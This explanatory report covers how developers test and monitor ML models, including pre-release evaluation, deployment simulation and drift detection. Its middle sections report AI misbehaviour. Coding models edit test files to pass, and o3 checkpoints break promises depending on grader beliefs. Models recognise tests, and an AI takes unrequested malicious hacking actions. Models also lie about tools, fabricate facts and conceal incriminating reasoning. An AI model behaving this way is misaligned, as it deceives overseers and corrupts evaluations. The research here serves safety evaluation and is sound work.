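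Silent data corruption is harder to detect than a crash because the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the damage may appear later as a loss spike, or stay hidden and lower the quality of the finished model. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, 37 (5.5%) involved silent corruption or other numerical errors. They traced all 37 to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

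*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports older estimates that silent corruption accounted for about 1.4% of hardware failures at Meta and occurred once every week or two in Google's clusters. The newer 5.5% figure also covers other numerical errors, so it does not show that corruption has become more common. All these figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the company's defective GPUs, because a chip could pass a general test and fail only on particular training data. About 40% of the faults emerged around a year after deployment, so testing before installation was not enough. When engineers restarted one suspicious run ten times from the same checkpoint, at least six runs spiked, at different steps, while others ran normally. A software bug would normally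 recur at the same point, so this pattern suggested a faulty chip.

To find a faulty GPU, ByteDance gives two groups of machines the same batch and removes all randomness from the calculation. Healthy machines then produce identical numbers, so any difference points to the faulty group. Engineers replay the step on that group to identify the GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents and that the first comparison adds only 3% to the running time.

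### Testing saved checkpoints

Developers also test the model during training by giving successive checkpoints the same set of questions. *K2-Horizon* describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps and keeping one about every 5,000 steps for evaluation. If a model's score in arithmetic falls between two checkpoints while its loss keeps improving, the developers know which stretch of training to examine.

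The same scores become misleading when developers use them to pick the best checkpoint. Every score includes some luck, and the highest of many scores tends to include more good luck than the rest. If $k$ checkpoints all have true accuracy $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the expected top score is roughly

$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, $c_k$ is about 1.87. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%, the best will score about 82.4% on a test of 1,000 questions, and about 87.5% on a test of 100. On fresh questions it would fall back to 80%. The formula assumes that luck varies independently between checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints get many of the same questions right, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

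The remedy is to report the chosen checkpoint's score on a test that was not used to choose it. Some developers average the parameters of several late checkpoints instead of picking one. K2-Horizon's developers averaged the last four or six checkpoints from the main stage of training for most of their models, and Poolside averaged the last ten for its base model.

### Why a rising reward is weak evidence

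In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, can rise because the model gets better at the tasks or because it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Redwood Research trained two models on coding problems and rewarded them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files.

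A model could also behave well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. It would earn the same reward as a model that wanted to follow its developers' intentions, so developers could not use the training log to tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

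The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$, the measure is

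$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

with leadership always wanting the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Having two opposed parties matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might suspect a test.

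In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a coding task that required that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. The striking change is the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership then wanted the task finished. The gap also widened from the early checkpoint to the late one in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

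The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and replaced leadership with users or a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

Some evidence suggests that the method measures what it should. On one of Redwood's two test-editing models, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one style choice, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. On the other model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. But the main result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could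 track the gap during training as an early warning, though nobody has yet shown that this would catch a problem in time.

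## What do controlled tests before release establish?

After training a model, developers usually test it on held-out cases, which were not used in training. A test of a language model should fix the instructions, tools and number of attempts, as well as the inputs, labels and scoring method, because changing any of these can change the score.

When two versions answer the same cases, the developer can compare them case by case. Suppose the lender tests an old and a new document classifier on the same 1,000 documents, and they sort 900 and 920 correctly. If the lender had used a different 1,000 documents for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points could well be luck. With shared documents, only the disagreements matter. If $b$ is the number of documents that only the new version gets right, $c$ the number that only the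 old version gets right, and $n$ the total, the gain and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, the gain is still 2 points but the standard error is only 0.6 points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The lender can then conclude that the new version is better on documents like those in the test. The lender's credit model is harder to test, because the newest labeled loans are already a year old.

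### Coverage and representativeness

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in the usual tests of language models. The tests may cover too few situations, their inputs are often unlike ordinary use, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Tests before release can miss failures that their prompts don't cover. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, for example, uses real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all had a failure rate of 0.0% on its extremism prompts. But in ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and at 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for its three successors, in order.

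Even a representative test needs many cases to measure rare failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

Testing on difficult prompts produces more failures to study, but the failure rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, compared with 0.038% of replies in production. With GPT-5.2, the test rate fell by 87% and the production rate by 53%, so the test correctly showed an improvement but overestimated its size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, cautions that error rates on these prompts are not representative of average traffic.

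### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

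The summary measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The questions may have made the models more suspicious, and nobody checked whether the models answered honestly.

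Counting how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested is a poor substitute for asking it whether it was. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results for two Claude models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. The classifier might be detecting differences in style that the models never connect with testing.

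A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" when it released Claude Sonnet 5. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an earlier experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model took covert actions, which suggests that awareness can cause changes in behaviour.

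A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it expects no real consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise in which the UK institute gave Astra difficult problems and apparent internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets that its task did not cover. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

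In separate tests for deception and sabotage, Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given these rates and because testing lasted only three days.

### Testing on live traffic

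Shadow running makes the same comparison as a held-out test, but on a copy of live traffic. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models* explains that the new version must not write to live databases or trigger other actions. tianpan.co's *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the new version can process the copy after the user has received a reply, so users don't wait longer.

Shadow running usually lacks labels, so if the lender's old and new credit models disagree on 600 of a month's 10,000 applications, the lender knows which applications to examine but not which model is right about each one. In a conversation, shadow running also tests only the new version's next reply, because the user then responds to the old version's answer.

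With a canary release, the developer can also see how the few users who get the new version react to it. Google's *Canarying Releases* says that this requires a way to limit the release, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a link between that judgement and the decision to continue. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimated in 2019 that canary releases could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its own services. That estimate was for ordinary software releases, and a slow loss of accuracy in an AI system would be harder to catch than a crash.

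If the lender releases a new model in one city first, a difference in results may come from the city rather than the model. A randomised comparison, or A/B test, avoids this problem by assigning each applicant to a version at random. The lender should then count defaults per applicant rather than per borrower, because the versions may approve different kinds of applicants.

Suppose both versions approve half of all applicants, but the new one raises defaults from 250 to 275 per 10,000 applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender would need about 64,000 applicants per version. Collecting them would take nearly 13 months, and the last labels would arrive a year later. A canary release to 5% of applicants would take almost six years to collect enough.

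AWS's *Continuous deployment* describes systems that automatically promote the new version if it wins an A/B test. Defaults take too long to appear for the lender to use them in such a system. It would need a faster measure, such as the number of completed loans, but a model could score better on that measure by approving riskier borrowers.

| Design | Inputs | How the versions compare | Who receives the new version's answers |
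|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The evaluator fixes them | Same cases, known labels | Nobody |
| Shadow running | Live requests | Same requests, usually no labels | Nobody |
| Canary release | Live requests | Different users, perhaps unlike each other | A small share of users |
| Randomised comparison | Live requests | Different users, assigned by chance | Users assigned to it |

### Replaying past conversations

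OpenAI's deployment simulation resembles shadow running but uses recorded conversations, so developers can run it before the new model receives any live traffic. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a chosen user message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
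3. Run an automated search of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concerned deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, so the rates also depend on its accuracy.

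The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and froze new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts 7. The two methods gave different predictions for five of these changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five were the extremism results, for which the difficult prompts had predicted no change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

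Predicting exact rates was harder. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If the forecast rate is $p$ and $K$ of $N$ sampled replies showed the behaviour, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower penalty than a forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rates on 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was no lower (p-value = 0.66). The researchers had corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse relative to that forecast.

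A few behaviours had a large effect on this average. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its prediction for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was off by a factor of 21.

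The simulation beat the forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 where they changed less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but developers don't learn which rates changed this much until after release, so they cannot choose in advance to trust the simulation only on those categories. Across all the releases studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

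The automated search for new misbehaviour, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with that model and was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues treat the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour and they made the check in hindsight.

### An unrealistic environment or different conversations?

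A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ replies to conversations recorded with model $B$, and $r(A)$ the real rate for $A$. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

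The left side compares the forecast with the outcome. The first factor on the right isolates the effect of using older conversations, and the second that of an unrealistic environment. These effects can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used in the live service, a problem they have since addressed.

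OpenAI's later work on GPT-5.6 gives some support to this explanation. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to regenerate replies in GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. It also began comparing the old and new models in the same simulation, so that errors affecting both equally would cancel. However, it had changed the software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic.

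Agents are harder to simulate, because their tools can change files or send data. Letting an unreleased model use live tools could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model produce the tools' responses. A judge model tested the realism of this method by comparing real and simulated continuations of the same coding task. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

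### Can models recognise the simulation?

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real traffic, simulations and conventional tests, using three measures. Metagaming here means reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat the model's answer.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
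| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The simulation was close to real traffic on all three. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file named "solution.py".

A later simulation of agents matched the original traffic less closely. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

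When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but a model could have been aware without showing it in its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Public conversations and excluded traffic

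Outside researchers cannot normally see private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Results from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

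Public data is useful for rough comparisons of chatbots, but much less so for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. Outsiders also cannot see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

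Even the private data covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, and other companies' software. A hospital that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.4, with its own instructions and patient files, cannot assume it will see the same rates. Past conversations also cannot include uses that only the new model makes possible.

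Tests before release can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times per billion messages. OpenAI therefore continues to use difficult prompts and deliberate attacks, although models have passed tests before release and still failed in use.

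## Does a change in incoming data mean that a model has got worse?

When labels are missing, it is easiest to monitor whether new inputs resemble the reference data. A difference is a good reason to check the model, but it is weak evidence that the model has got worse, because inputs can change without harming performance. A model can also start to fail while its inputs look the same.

### How software compares old and new data

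For a single numerical column, a common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Software computes the share of cases at or below each value $x$, once for the new data and once for the reference data, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

If the share of the lender's applicants who are under 30 rises from 20% to 30%, the KS distance for age is at least 0.10. The Mayo Clinic uses KS tests on its radiology algorithms, and Cook and colleagues also set alerts for new categories in the data, such as a new scanner model.

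Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which divides a column, or the model's score, into bins. If $p_j$ is the share of new cases in bin $j$ and $q_j$ the share of reference cases,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

With two bins, under 30 and everyone else, the lender's change gives a PSI of 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) − 0.10 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about 0.054. By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means that the population is stable, one from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and above 0.25 the model may need rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these levels to a 1994 book on credit scoring. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without considering the rates of false alarms or misses.

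Checking one column at a time misses changes in how columns combine. Suppose incomes and loan sizes each have the same distribution as last year, but the largest loans now go to people with low incomes. A kernel distance can detect this because it compares whole cases. A kernel $k(a,b)$ scores the similarity of two cases, from 1 for identical cases down towards 0 for very different ones. The best-known kernel distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

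$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. If nothing has changed, an old case is on average as similar to a new case as to another old one, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, software repeatedly pools the old and new cases, splits them at random and recomputes the distance. If only 1% of these recomputed distances are as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

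Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases held back from training. The lender must first remove columns such as the application date, which would separate old from new perfectly but reveal nothing useful. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference. If it finds one, the columns it relies on most suggest what changed.

For text, software first uses a model to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The lender could then compare this month's chatbot messages with last year's using a kernel distance or a classifier. Comparing only the average embeddings takes less computation but misses changes that cancel out, such as an increase in both very short and very long messages. An alarm might mean that customers have begun asking about payment holidays, which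 the chatbot handles badly, or that they have begun writing in Spanish, which it may handle well. Someone has to read a sample of the unusual messages to find out.

### How many alarms occur when nothing has changed?

Suppose the lender tests 14 independent columns every day at the 5% level. Over 30 days it runs 420 tests, and should expect 420 × 0.05 = 21 false alarms. The chance of at least one on any given day is

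$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

If the columns are related, as income and loan size are, false alarms tend to fall on the same days, but the expected total is still 21.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Dividing by 14 reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a day, but the chance of at least one over the month is still about 78%. To keep the monthly chance to 5%, the lender would have to divide by 420 and test each column at the 0.012% level. That makes real changes harder to detect. A change that moves a column's average by three standard errors would have an 85% chance of setting off an alarm at the 5% level, but only about a 20% chance at the 0.012% level.

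PSI has a different problem, because the usual alarm levels ignore the number of cases. If the reference set is large and nothing has changed, $n \times \text{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of new cases and $B$ the number of bins. The average PSI is therefore about $(B-1)/n$. With 10 bins, that is 0.045 for 200 new cases but 0.18 for 50, which is close to the alarm level of 0.2 that many teams use.

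Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the effect by drawing daily batches at random from the reference data, a census dataset with 14 columns, so any alarm was false. Singh used 10 bins and set the alarm level at 0.2.

| New cases per day | Average PSI expected by chance | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
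| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0 |

The chi-square formula explains the first row. By that formula, the PSI of a single column would exceed 0.2 on about 35% of days, so at least one of 14 independent columns would exceed it almost every day. But for batches of 100, the formula predicts only about 7 alarm days, far fewer than the 29 in the table. Nearly empty bins may account for the difference, since PSI contains the logarithm of a ratio and can jump when a bin holds only one or two cases. The safe batch size therefore depends on the data, and 200 cases may be too few for other datasets.

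Potgieter and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with the higher alarm level of 0.25. With 10 bins and no change, PSI crossed that level in 23.6% of batches of 50 and 0.9% of batches of 100. A moderate real change, with a true PSI of 0.1, set off the alarm in 55% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500. The larger batches gave the correct result, because 0.1 is below the alarm level, but Potgieter and colleagues treat the 0.03% as a failure to detect change. The weakness is in the alarm level itself, which nobody derived from the amount of change that would harm a model.

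With 10,000 applications a month, chance causes little variation in the lender's data, but whether a change raises an alarm depends heavily on the measure. The rise in applicants under 30 means 1,000 more of them a month, yet its PSI of 0.054 counts as stable. A KS test on the same data would find any distance above about 0.014 significant at the 5% level, and would flag changes far too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that the critical value for PSI should fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins. Potgieter and colleagues have the bank first choose the largest acceptable change in any bin, such as 5 percentage points. Their method then calculates the alarm level from that choice, the number of cases and the number of bins.

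### Drift and accuracy in hospital data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 to study a large, real change in medical images. They examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital group from 2016 to 2020, and a model that checked them for 14 conditions. Their best drift detector combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs, and compared periods using a kernel distance. It detected the start of the pandemic and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC (the chance that it scores a patient with a condition above one without it) hardly changed.

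The drift may have done some harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the AUROC could not show whether the model handled the new disease safely. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected that software too. Averages can also hide losses on individual conditions. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for some conditions moved more.

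The detector was also much more sensitive to some changes than others. In samples of 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With samples of 500, it never detected an increase in male patients, even at 50%. A small clinic could therefore go months without an alarm because it had too few images.

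Even harmless drift can make a performance check out of date. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same mix as its patients, and the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. The measured accuracy is 90.8%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the check still gives 90.8% until someone changes the sample. The model is no worse for either sex, and a drift alarm would show that the sample needs updating.

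Some drift coincides with clear harm. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, examined a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The drift detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage. At another hospital, it flagged a change in the number of BNP tests, which are used to diagnose heart failure, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector also flagged a change in the number of D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots, and this change coincided with lower accuracy in several groups. The sizes of these falls are uncertain, because the reported margins cover variation from retraining the model but not chance variation among patients.

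New equipment can have similar effects. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports that a model for checking feeding tubes on X-rays did worse on every new set of images tested. It also reports that a detector based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged sudden changes in the equipment's manufacturer or the patients' ages.

### Which signals are related to harm?

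In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift detectors respond to harm or just to change. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran them through two models. Two monitors used a kernel distance to check for drift. One compared the images' embeddings, taken just before the model's final layer, and the other compared the model's outputs. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

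The researchers then changed the embeddings in directions that the final layer ignores. If the final layer computes $Wh + b$ from an embedding $h$, adding any $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$ leaves the outputs exactly as they were:

$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$$

The embedding monitor raised an alarm on all six of these changes, and the output monitor raised none. The alarms correctly indicated that the embeddings had drifted, but the model's answers were the same.

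Monitoring outputs alone is not a complete solution. The researchers measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. Three signals based on outputs predicted this harm better than simple baselines did, while embedding signals did not. But an embedding signal was the best predictor of losses in AUROC. In 22 of 60 combinations of model and alteration, one measure of how well probabilities matched outcomes improved. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal.

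Both models were weak on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave the same result for changes that left outputs untouched. However, the changes were artificial, so the alarm rates may not apply to changes that occur in hospitals.

### When the inputs stay the same

Concept shift can do harm even when the inputs stay the same. For example, higher interest rates can make the same applicants riskier. If the default rate rises from 5% to 8%, the detectors described above will raise alarms no more often than before, and each month's 5,000 loans will include 150 extra defaults. By the time the first month's labels arrive a year later, the lender will have made 12 months of such loans, with 1,800 extra defaults among them.

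If the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not, anything that software computes from the inputs will also have the same distribution as before. This includes embeddings, the model's outputs and its stated confidence. Any alarm based on these is then exactly as likely after the change as before it, however good the detector. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data have the same limit unless they add assumptions about how labels relate to inputs.

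*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this limit and demonstrates it with photographs. A monitor that estimated a model's error from the images alone separated corrupted batches from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only their labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, no better than guessing.

The paper also examines a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. In 2021, when small investors drove up the prices of "meme stocks", the average correlation between the model's rankings and later returns fell to about −0.07, but market volatility did not indicate the drop. Over the full history, a monitor based on inputs separated good days from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.72 for one that used the model's past results. These figures come from a simulation on historical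 data for one group of stocks and may not generalise, but the input monitor's poor performance is what one would expect from the proof under concept shift.

Many real changes are easier to detect because the inputs and their relation to the labels change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such mixed changes can be detectable without labels. For example, higher interest rates might also discourage some people from applying, which the lender would see in its applications. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes gradual changes that don't show up when the first and last periods are compared, but may be traceable through the periods in between. If two types of customer slowly exchange their typical incomes, the overall income distribution looks the same at the beginning and end, but not halfway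 through.

### Should an alarm trigger retraining?

Some systems retrain automatically when a detector raises an alarm, so a false alarm can make the model worse. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested this on artificial data streams with one sudden concept shift each. The models learned continuously from labelled cases, and each alarm reset them to start from scratch. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with more errors. In two they were associated with fewer errors, and the other eight showed no clear relation.

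Resetting the model helped when the shift was severe. When the shift was mild, a model that kept learning without resetting did about as well as one with a perfect detector. In runs where a real detector correctly found the mild shift, the model made more errors than either of these, probably mainly because of extra resets.

Even a correct alarm about rising errors may not justify retraining. Suppose the lender's outcome records become less reliable while the true relation between applications and defaults stays the same. Measured errors will rise, but the old model is still the best available, and retraining it on the unreliable records could make it worse. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between a model's loss, its adaptation and this kind of drift "rather vague". Vaquet and Hinder also cite an earlier study in which drift raised the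 loss only slightly on the real datasets it examined. It is therefore safer for the lender to investigate after an alarm, and to test a retrained model before using it.

### Testing repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the lender fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If the lender keeps adding new cases to the same sample and tests after each addition, each test is another chance for a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced tests raise the overall chance to about 19%, and with unlimited tests a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

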